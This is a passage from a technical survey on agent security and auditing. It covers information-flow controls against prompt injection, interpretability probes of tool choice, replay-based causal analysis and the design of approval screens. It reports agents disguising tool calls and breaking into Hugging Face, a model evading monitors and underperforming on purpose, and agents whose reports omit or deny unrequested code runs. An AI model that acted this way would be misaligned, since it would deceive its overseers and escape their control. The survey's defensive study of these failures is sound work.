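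Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give two basic checks:

- *Permitted flow.* The agent may send data only if every recipient is on the data's list of readers.
- *Trusted action.* The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision to take it.

The first check lets `weekly_report` email the sales team but blocks `upload` from creating link L, because "anyone" is not on the folder's list. The check works only if the rule for `upload` names "anyone" as the recipient, so whoever writes the rule has to know the service's default.

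The second check is a defence against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in an email or web page. It would not stop the open link, since a real user asked for the report. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tests a policy in which an action that sends data out has to pass only one of the two checks, on the view that a trusted request to release data is intentional. That policy would allow `upload`, so an office that wants to block the link must require both checks.

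If the harness treats `share` as a single tool, it checks the call to `share` but not the call to `upload` inside it. The office can put the check on `upload` itself, or write a rule for `share` based on the effect set from static analysis. Costa and colleagues' method for labelling results also requires a list of everything a tool may read and write.

### CaMeL

Edoardo Debenedetti and co-authors proposed CaMeL in 2025. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions:

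1. One language model sees the user's request and writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. It doesn't see the data that the program will handle.
2. An interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs to understand outside text, such as finding a date in an email, a second model reads the text. This model can't call tools, and it must return its answer in a fixed format.
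3. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and with who may receive it.
4. Before each tool call, a rule written for that tool examines the labels and allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction in an email can still make the second model return a wrong date, but it can't add a step to the plan.

The usual test is AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, some of which contain injected instructions. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report that CaMeL completed 67 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, whereas *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) gives 77 per cent. The figures probably come from different versions of the CaMeL paper. Tallam and Miller also estimate that CaMeL's second model roughly doubles the number of model calls, and they expect large organisations to struggle with separate rules for hundreds of tools.

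CaMeL's strict mode also tracks *implicit flows*, in which data leaks by affecting which steps run. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), attacks that corrupted data rather than adding instructions succeeded in 49.1 per cent of attempts on an unprotected agent, in 23.1 per cent with CaMeL's normal tracking, and in none with strict tracking. According to the paper, complete rules are much harder to write for real systems than for a benchmark.

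### FIDES

With CaMeL, the plan can't change in response to what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model continue to choose one action at a time:

1. FIDES labels each part of a tool's result. An email's sender may be trusted and its text untrusted.
2. If a part would make the model's context less trusted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
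3. The model can pass the variable to another tool. FIDES fills in the contents and their label when the call is made.
4. If the model needs to know something about the contents, it can ask a separate model without tools. The answer can be limited to a type, such as yes or no.
5. The model may also open the variable. Its context then takes on the variable's label, which restricts what it may do afterwards.
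6. FIDES checks the labels before every tool call and refuses any call that breaks a rule.

On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded with the checks switched on. Costa and colleagues had marked every kind of field the attacks use as untrusted, so the result shows that the checks work when somebody has labelled the dangerous data correctly.

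The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The last column is the plain average of the other four.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

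Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES scores eight points higher than an ordinary agent with the same checks, but an office deciding whether to adopt it would care more that it scores 34 points lower than an agent with no checks. Some of that loss is deliberate, because several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the rules forbid. The rest comes largely from the model's mistakes with variables, and using a stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41 to 68 per cent.

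FIDES does not track implicit flows. Costa and colleagues argue that tracking them would rule out almost any public action after the agent has read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small formal language for agent programs that does track implicit flows, and proves a probabilistic form of non-interference. The paper also warns that without this tracking, protection is weakest where data can act as instructions, as it can in a language model.

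### The 2026 successors

Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, question the comparison behind these losses. An agent without checks usually has to ask a person before each consequential action, so its score assumes unlimited approvals, while the score for FIDES assumes none. They therefore counted how many approvals each agent needed on the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and how many tasks it finished without asking at all. Their own agent, PRUDENTIA, adds planning to FIDES. It tells the model which rules apply and makes it justify opening a variable. These are the results with the model o3-mini:

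| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks finished with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary, asks only when a check fails | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 per cent against 75.7). No people took part in the test, and the researchers assumed that a user would approve every action leading to a completed task.

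Part of the saving comes from letting a user vouch for data instead of actions. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can declare the email trustworthy once, and the agent can then do all ten. Kolluri and colleagues did not extend this to releasing private data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. The open link releases private data, so the office would still have to decide on each such link.

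Other results are less encouraging. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that writes a full plan and checks it before running anything. Even without flow control, at most 0.4 per cent of attacks succeeded. Adding flow control stopped the four attacks that had succeeded, bringing the rate to zero across 949 attack runs. But it also cut the share of tasks completed from 53 to 29 per cent, because the checker rejected many harmless plans that passed untrusted results into sensitive actions.

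*Kaer* (2026) tries to help systems of several agents recover when a plan is blocked. An agent that can't finish a step reports the reason by choosing from a few fixed conditions, which leaves no room for a hidden instruction. The planner then drafts a new plan that must satisfy all the same rules.

The completion rates of CaMeL, FIDES, PRUDENTIA and SPA can't be ranked against each other because they come from different models, rules and labels. In all of the results, strict checks with correct labels stop nearly every attack in the benchmark. The unsolved problem is how much ordinary work those checks also stop. None of these tests measures accidental disclosure, where a stored skill shares too much without any attack.

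### When labelled data passes through a model

Suppose the office agent reads the sales figures in the morning and, in the same session, writes to a customer about brochures in the afternoon. The figures are still in the model's context, so the letter could depend on them. A cautious system labels the letter "sales" and refuses to send it. By evening, everything the agent writes has that label, so the system can't use it to tell which messages actually depend on the figures. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this *label explosion*. But if the system drops the label, it won't stop a letter that mentions last week's revenue.

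CaMeL and FIDES avoid the problem by keeping the data out of the main model's context, but this works only if the model doesn't need to see the data. When it does, limiting answers to yes or no helps because each answer reveals at most one bit. Even so, ten such answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities. Costa and colleagues also describe a method by Siddiqui and co-authors that finds the messages that influenced an answer, has the model rewrite the answer using only those messages, and labels the new answer based on them.

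Another approach estimates how much each input affected the output. *GIF* (2026) makes tiny changes to the model's internal representation of an input and measures how far its predictions shift. A large shift means that a lot of information flows from the input to the output. This method can miss an input's effect when the model is certain. If a note that reads "do not send" makes the model certain of its answer, a tiny change to the note's representation may not shift the prediction, even though the note decided the answer. Removing an input and checking whether the answer changes can also miss its effect if another input contains the same information. For example, if the revenue figure appears in both a spreadsheet and a summary, the answer stays the same when only one of them is removed.

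In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use *attention*, the part of a language model that carries information from one position in the text to another. They prove that in a standard model, a small change to an input can affect the output only through positions that attend to that input. Attention alone doesn't show whether the model used an input, because a model can attend strongly to an input without using it, or attend weakly to one it depends on. Sightline therefore learns from labelled examples which patterns of attention indicate use. It then uses further examples to set a threshold that misses no more than a chosen share of real data flows, such as 1 per cent.

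The researchers tested Sightline on calls to language models from 2,103 families of open-source projects. Only 12 to 14 per cent of the inputs had no effect on the output, so labelling everything was right most of the time. With the threshold at 1 per cent, Sightline removed 44 to 66 per cent of the unnecessary labels, depending on the model. Out of every 100 inputs, it correctly removed the label from about six to nine and wrongly removed it from about one. Each call took 0.12 to 0.20 seconds. An office that uses a closed model can run an open one over the same text instead, with nearly the same accuracy.

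In recorded AgentDojo sessions, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels with a looser limit of 5 per cent. A strict policy based on the remaining labels blocked all 34 attack calls, but with so few calls, the true failure rate could still be as high as 8 per cent.

Misses accumulate in a chain of skills. If each step independently loses a label 1 per cent of the time, a ten-step chain loses it about 10 per cent of the time. The 1 per cent is also an average over calls like those used to set the threshold, so it doesn't cover inputs designed to slip past the tool.

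An auditor who can wait until the run is over has more evidence to work with. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs flows from an agent's full log, including its stored memory and the reasoning text the model wrote. It looks for content that reappears, even in other words; content that changed the agent's choice of action without reappearing; and content saved in one session and used in another. NeuroTaint examines each step inside a skill when the log shows those steps, but when the log shows only the skill's name, someone has to label the skill as a whole, and the detail about its steps is lost.

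On a benchmark of 400 scenarios, 92 per cent of the flows NeuroTaint reported were real, and it found 93.5 per cent of the real ones. On a combined score of these two measures, where the maximum is 1, NeuroTaint reached 0.93 and FIDES 0.52. The audit added a quarter of a second per run on average. Cai and colleagues built the benchmark around the three kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for, and FIDES keeps no labels between sessions, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how the two would compare in an office. The second kind of flow is the hardest to find in a log, because the text that influenced the agent leaves no trace in the action the agent took.

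## Finding out why the agent combined the skills it did

Suppose the office agent reads the storage service's note that the link will expire in seven days unless someone posts it on a web page, and then runs its page-publishing skill. A provenance record shows that the agent published the link, but the office also needs to know why. The office should filter such notes if the note prompted the model, or restrict the publishing skill if the model publishes every link it receives.

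An investigator has three separate questions:

- What did the routine do? For example, did `upload` create an open link?
- Why did the model call the routine?
- Did the model foresee the effect?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text through many layers of arithmetic. The numbers it computes along the way are its *activations*, and *interpretability* researchers try to work out what they represent.

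When `share` is stored as code, the model calls it by writing only the skill's name and the folder. The harness runs the code outside the network and returns only the result, as text, so the network's activations can't show what `share` did. They can provide evidence about why the model chose `share` and whether the network held any information about outsiders' access at that moment. When `share` is stored as written instructions, the model chooses each step itself, so its activations can provide evidence about every choice in the routine, but still not about what the tools do.

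Foresight needs a definition that an experiment can test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a study by Hanna and Ameisen of whether language models plan rhymes. To count as planning, the model had to represent the rhyming word before writing it, and this representation had to affect what the model wrote. By the same standard, the office's model foresaw the open link if it represented outsiders' access before the call and this representation influenced the call.

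### Circuit tracing

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic published a method called *circuit tracing*, which maps how a model gets from one prompt to its next word:

1. Train a substitute for the parts of the network that are hardest to read. The substitute imitates their output using *features*, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable concept.
2. Run the prompt through this *replacement model* and record which features are active.
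3. Calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the possible next words. The result is an *attribution graph*, with arrows from the words of the prompt through the features to the output.
4. Strengthen or suppress features in the original model to test whether the graph is right.

When the researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph showed a path through features for Texas to "Austin". Replacing those features with ones for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". In the office, an investigator could graph the step where the model names the page-publishing skill. A strong path from the words "seven days" to that name would suggest that the note prompted the choice.

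*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* explains that the method holds attention fixed. The graph can therefore show that the note influenced the choice, but not why the model attended to the note.

Circuit tracing is slow. According to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), one graph for a simple question about an image takes 20 minutes on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, tracing a run with 50 tool calls would take about 17 hours, even with only one graph per call. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) limits the work by tracing only selected words of a model's reasoning. An investigator could do the same with the words that name a skill.

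*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) applied related methods to tool use. The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. When the researchers copied the activations at one late layer from the "write" run into the "discuss" run, the model called the tool in every held-out case.

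The researchers then averaged the difference in activations between the two kinds of run and tested it in long customer-service conversations with 16 to 43 tools. Subtracting it from the model's activations stopped 36.7 per cent of the tool calls, and adding it produced a call in 70.0 per cent of the turns where the model had answered in text. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect.

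Gong and colleagues found that much of the tendency to call a tool came from the standing text around the request. The template that shows the model how to format a call alone brought the probability of a call close to 1. Verbs such as "discuss" suppressed this tendency, while verbs such as "write" left it mostly unchanged. If an office agent calls skills too readily, the cause may therefore be the harness's instructions rather than anything the user wrote. But the study only examined whether the model calls a tool, so it does not explain why the model would choose `share` over a skill that makes private links.

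### Probes and steering

A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that probes could predict which requests needed a tool before the model had written anything. Their AUROC was 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen positive case than to a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

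Information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its behaviour. In the same work, probes could detect the need for a tool even when the model didn't express it in its output. Detecting "outsiders can open this" with a probe would therefore meet only half of the test for foresight.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, used a model's activations to predict which tool it would choose. For each tool, they averaged the activations from two or three example requests, then predicted the tool for a new request by finding the closest average. A program that saw only the text of the request predicted the tool about as well, so the prediction may reflect the topic of the request rather than a choice the model has already made.

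Changing the activations gives stronger evidence. In a form of *steering*, Wu and colleagues added the difference between two tools' average activations to the activations for a new request. Across eight models and a list of 15 tools, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of pairs. Without steering, the models named that tool in at most 1 per cent.

Steering worked poorly where an office would need it most. It never switched a call between near-synonyms such as `send_email` and `send_message`. On a set of real services, it usually picked the right subject area but picked the right service only about a third of the time. With 150 tools, its success rate on three models fell to 20–25 per cent. Steering between two versions of `upload`, one for open links and one for private links, would be at least as hard.

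*Beyond the Black Box* (2026) comes closest to testing foresight. It trained probes to predict how risky a model's next action would be. The probes worked on recorded runs of two open models, though the risk probe needed extra care with tools from a different collection. The paper does not claim that the signal controls what the model does. A risk probe could flag `share` just because it sends data out, even if the model had no information about the link's access setting.

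Researchers published several studies of tool selection in 2026, but most concern a single decision. *Structured but Silent* (2026) notes that earlier probing work mainly examined whether to call a tool or whether a call would fail. There are still very few studies of why a model follows one stored skill with another, or whether it expected a particular side effect.

### Concepts the model could put into words

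In July 2026, Gurnee and co-authors published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a way to list concepts that are active in a model but absent from its output. Their *Jacobian lens* measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model writes then or later. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J for that layer. For an activation h, the lens then computes

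scores = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where W is the model's own table for turning its final activations into scores for words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model say across many contexts.

The lens showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally identifying suspicious search results as a prompt injection. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed the words "secretly" and "trick". Readouts from safety tests contained "fake" and "fictional", and suppressing these concepts could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not shown before. This directly supports the earlier concern that a model may act more cautiously when it recognises a test.

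An investigator could apply the lens at the point where the model chooses `share`. A word such as "public" or "leak" would suggest that the model represented the risk, although "public" might refer to the brochures. Suppressing the word's representation would test whether it affected the choice. The absence of such words would prove little, because the lens finds only concepts that match a single token, its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network, and it misses most of the model's features.

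These methods require access to the network's activations, which an office that rents a closed model usually doesn't have. Running an open model over the same text would explain only the open model's choice. Even with access, the benefit is uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, reports that current tools such as activation oracles (models trained to answer questions about activations) have not clearly helped AI agents that audit other models.

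### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This *chain of thought* is much easier to use than activations. If the office agent writes "the link expires in seven days, so I should post it", the investigator has a good lead. If it writes that anyone will be able to open the link and still calls `share`, that is strong evidence that it foresaw the effect.

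A model's account can also be wrong. In Anthropic's 2025 circuit-tracing work, a model added 36 and 59. When asked how, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one, but its activations showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit.

The agent's written reasoning may also leave out relevant information. The system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines *monitorability* as the extent to which the chain of thought contains incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can also control its written reasoning better. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors during sabotage tasks.

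OpenAI emphasises that these findings come largely from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. It found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of over 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour. If the monitors that raised those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra is harder to monitor. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

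The open link poses a different problem because the model may have had nothing to hide. If its reasoning never mentions access, the model may have considered the risk without writing it down, or it may never have considered it. The investigator can learn more by changing what the model sees and checking whether its choice changes.

### Replaying a run with one thing changed

To test the effect of the expiry note, an investigator can restore the model's input from just before it chose the publishing skill, then rerun the choice 20 times with the original note and 20 times with the plain message "Upload complete" in its place. If the model chooses to publish 14 times with the note (70 per cent) and once without it (5 per cent), that is good evidence that the note prompted the original choice.

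*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses this kind of replay, changing the context at one decision and sampling only that decision. The test takes little compute and is safe because it never carries out the chosen action. To find out what happens later in the run, the investigator has to continue it in a sandbox. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) does this for search agents, deleting one of ten search results and rerunning everything from that point.

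An investigator can also replace a skill. *CIPO* (2026) describes a training method that replaces a composite skill with the first tool inside it and lets the agent continue. In the office, the call to `share` would become a call to `collect`. If the agent then attaches the archive to the email, the open link probably came from the stored `share` routine. If it calls `upload` instead, the model tends to choose the same path even without `share`.

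Replacing something with a plausible alternative is usually better than deleting it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) argues that removing a step puts the system in a situation outside its normal operation. If a call to `share` returned nothing, for example, the model might try again, which would reveal little about the note.

### Separating a cause from a second chance

Rerunning a failed task can succeed by luck, so *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) compares each proposed fix with a placebo. The study collected 62 failed runs from a simulated shop's back office, and 13 models each chose one step in each run and proposed a replacement action. The test software restored the state before that step, substituted the new action and let the original agent continue five times. For the placebo, it did the same with the agent's original action. The score is the success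 rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

For the placebo, the software picked a step at random and repeated the original action, and 27.7 per cent of continuations still succeeded. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points after subtracting the placebo result, but the differences between the 13 models were too uncertain to rank them. There were five failures that no model could repair.

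Agreement between models was a poor guide to which repairs would work. In 87 per cent of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that other models chose most often. That was the highest rate of any model, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs. A successful repair also doesn't prove that the chosen step was the original cause. For example, making the storage service's links private would repair the sales report regardless of why the model called `share`.

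Canale and Soulis also tested models that watched each run and could replace one action before it happened. GPT-6.1 Sol improved the outcome by 45.2 points when it could study runs known to have failed, but by 30.6 points when it watched the same runs live. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. An agent that explains past failures well may still monitor live runs poorly.

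### Why two sound methods can blame different steps

In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) looks for the decisive step by asking the model to make each decision again and continuing the run from there. But if the office agent checks a calendar before it decides to use `share`, redoing the calendar check also redoes the decision about `share`, so the check may seem to matter even if it had no influence.

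Shah proposes choosing the latest step at which trying again still changes the outcome. This method found the right step in a synthetic test, but all the demonstrations used simulated tools. Shah also cites a benchmark on which language models that simply read the transcript identified the decisive step only about 14 per cent of the time.

Mahale tests Shah's rule on an artificial four-step chain. One step retrieves a fact, a later step acts on it, and the other two have no effect. Mahale's own method holds the randomness in later steps fixed, so that redoing an irrelevant early step doesn't change the outcome. In 60 trials, Shah's rule identified the action as the cause every time, while Mahale's method identified the retrieval 52 times. Both answers are defensible, because Shah's rule finds where the outcome became fixed and Mahale's method finds which decision made the difference. An audit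 report should therefore state which meaning of "cause" it uses.

A step that scores zero may still have had an influence. In about one run in ten on Mahale's chain, the retrieval's direct effect exactly cancelled its effect through the later action. Rerunning a step also gives a score of zero if the step always makes the same decision. For example, the code of `share` always calls `upload`, so rerunning it shows no effect, even though that call creates the link.

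If a failure requires two bad decisions, such as sharing a whole folder and then publishing the link, testing them one at a time can make each seem fully responsible. Shah divides the responsibility using *Shapley values*, which average the difference each decision makes across all combinations of the others. In a synthetic failure that required two bad steps, the method assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, compared with a true total of 0.91, and assigned almost nothing to an irrelevant third step.

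Exact replay also depends on what the office recorded. Shah notes that hosted models can give different answers to the same input even at their least random setting, so an investigator should report how often a replay reproduces the original action. Mahale points out that the EU AI Act's right to an explanation of certain decisions has applied since August 2026, but the duties to keep logs and documentation that could support an explanation will not apply until December 2027.

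### How much of a learned skill a person can read

The form of a skill affects how easily an investigator can understand it. DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and co-authors published in 2021, learns a library of code by solving small programming tasks. It searches for programs that work and turns the fragments that recur in them into new functions. A person can read every line, but the functions have no meaningful names and often call one another, so working out what one does can take some effort.

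In LILO, which Gabriel Grand and co-authors introduced in 2023, a language model helps write programs, and a separate program extracts the fragments they share as new functions. The language model then looks at examples of each function in use and writes a name and short description for it. On average, LILO solved 77 per cent of text-editing tasks, compared with 44 per cent for DreamCoder. The figures were 97 and 95 per cent for tasks about simple scenes, and 49 and 29 per cent for drawing tasks.

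LILO's language model also helps solve the tasks, so documentation accounts for only part of these gains. Grand and co-authors found that the documentation improved performance by helping the model use the functions it had learned. But a name based on past uses, such as `share_party_photos`, can fail to mention that anyone can open the link.

Skills stored in a model's weights have no text to read. This includes skills stored in an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves, though an investigator can compare runs with the adapter on and off. Because the skill's decisions happen inside the network, activations can help explain how the skill itself works, although they still can't show what an outside service does.

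### Reading long transcripts

Before using any of these methods, an investigator has to find the decision worth studying, which can be difficult in a long transcript. *AgentTrails* (2026) starts with a table that counts how often each run used each tool, then matches similar activities across runs even if their order differs. In the office, this could show that the agent used the publishing skill only in runs where `share` had returned the expiry note.

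*CockpitHAT* (2026) connects two steps in a transcript if the later one:

- mentions something that the earlier one introduced;
- carries out a plan that the earlier one proposed;
- uses the earlier one's tool output;
- started because the earlier one called it or handed it work.

These connections leave less text to read, but they are only possible causes. The email and the published page would both connect to the link from `share`, and it would still take a replay to find out whether the note changed the outcome.

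METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what this work involves at a much larger scale. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined an incident in which agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They reconstructed events by tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

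The transcripts had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them and checked their method against the exact times of 20 tool calls. To find out how much was missing, they picked 100 random messages and looked for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 per cent of the relevant message activity. An office could run the same check by picking random open links and looking for the call that created each one.

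METR estimates that in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately disguised tool calls so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. All the cases METR found were small and obvious tests, but they show why an investigator should compare a transcript with records that the agent can't alter.

The investigators could not read everything themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One agent missed a large amount of data for an early chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, which could make deceptive behaviour sound more reasonable than it was. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, and METR could not rule out that these agents had deliberately misled it.

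METR still considers the help essential, because people could not have read that much material in the time available. An office that uses an AI agent to search its logs can first test the agent on a copy of the logs with a few planted events. If the agent misses a planted open link, its failure to find others is very little evidence that there are none.

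## Choosing what a person reviews and approves

Finding the cause of an open link does not undo any downloads by strangers. A person can prevent the link, but only if an approval request shows it and the person reads the request. What each approval covers determines how many requests there are and what they show. The office could ask for approval of each primitive action, each skill, each whole task or each effect.

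### Four units of approval

For one run of `weekly_report("sales")`, the four options compare like this:

| Unit | Requests | What the person sees | Is the open link visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive action | 4 | Read file names, pack archive, send archive to the storage service, send email | Only if the harness looks up the service's default setting |
| Skill | 5 | The name and input of each skill | No, because `upload(archive)` does not mention access |
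| Whole task | 1 | `weekly_report("sales")` | No |
| Effect | 4 | New archive, outside copy, open link, email | Yes, if the list of effects is complete |

The difference grows in larger chains. In the earlier example where each skill makes three calls, a person would have to answer 81 requests to approve every primitive action, 40 to approve every skill, or one to approve the task. The number of effects depends on how many of the 81 actions change or disclose something.

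One approval screen can list all four effects, so the person makes one decision and still sees the link between them. But the office has to know the effects in advance, from static analysis or a test run, and the list may be incomplete if the model chooses its own steps. The harness can therefore treat the approved list as a limit and request approval again before causing any effect not on it.

Asking for confirmation partway through a task can also save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming at intermediate points cut completion time by 13.54 per cent compared with confirming at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. These results don't show whether people caught more harmful actions.

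### How people respond to requests

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents, perhaps because they read plans more closely or because they often want a different plan.

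Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic also reports a controlled study of 1,053 paid testers. During each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

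The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the results to support making the automated check the default. Even so, the study is a reason not to rely on a long series of prompts, especially since the danger was visible in the text.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 105 of 290 reports about agents and files to problems with user review. In 80 reports, users had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Some reports involved both problems.

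*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that supervising an agent live helped people avoid manipulative websites, but also narrowed their attention and increased their mental load. Some participants missed actions while switching between the agent's written plan and the screen.

### Growth in the work to review

Agents also produce more work for people to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies 802 developers at a software company that had set a goal of doubling output with AI. It measures output in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that colleagues can review before the project adopts them. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

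The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

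The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so the study found no sudden drop in quality. But reversals are a poor measure of side effects like an open link, which can go unnoticed for months.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8 per cent of 239 respondents said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. *Level Up!* (2026) found no support for the idea that using AI to help with reviews eliminates the difficulty of reviewing.

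### A summary of effects before the run

An approval screen could describe in plain language what the whole chain will do. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on cases where the danger comes from earlier steps. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both acceptable.

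Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of screen:

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The inputs, the user's original restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
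| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Organising those facts around the consequence seemed to reduce harmful approvals by a further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this estimate is uncertain (95 per cent interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either of the last two screens. For the office, a short path (sales folder, archive, outside copy, open link) may therefore be more useful than one sentence about the link.

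Even the best screen let through almost a quarter of the harmful requests. Harmful requests are also much rarer in practice than in the experiment, and Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

### Who should write the summary

The agent could write the summary itself, but if it calls `share` without having read the code, it may leave out the open link even if it tries to be thorough.

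*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 coding sessions and found that agents' final reports mentioned only about one in eleven of their actions. Many omissions are reasonable, since nobody needs a list of every file the agent opened. But reports were no more complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so a reader can't tell from the amount of detail whether a session will need it.

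Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, tested a case closer to a hidden nested call. They gave agents an ordinary data task in a folder containing a file that could run unrequested code. The agent's own program would usually load the file directly in one condition, while a software library usually loaded it for the program in the other. The unrequested code ran in 23 of 45 direct trials and 39 of 45 indirect ones.

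Of the 62 trials in which the code ran, 49 ended with a report that did not mention the problem. Three reports denied that the code had run, including one from a trial where independent logs recorded 19 runs. The published counts imply that in at least 11 of the 49 trials, the agent had noted what the file did before its code first ran, so lack of knowledge explains only some of the omissions.

A better summary would draw on the skills' effect sets, earlier test runs and the harness's records. Hossain and colleagues used a monitor that recorded the agent's actions and where each file's contents came from, without relying on the agent's account. It detected 107 of 120 violations. Of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, it detected 69 with full records and 51 with incomplete ones. A summary should therefore list what its author could not check, such as "access setting unknown", and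 link each statement to its evidence.

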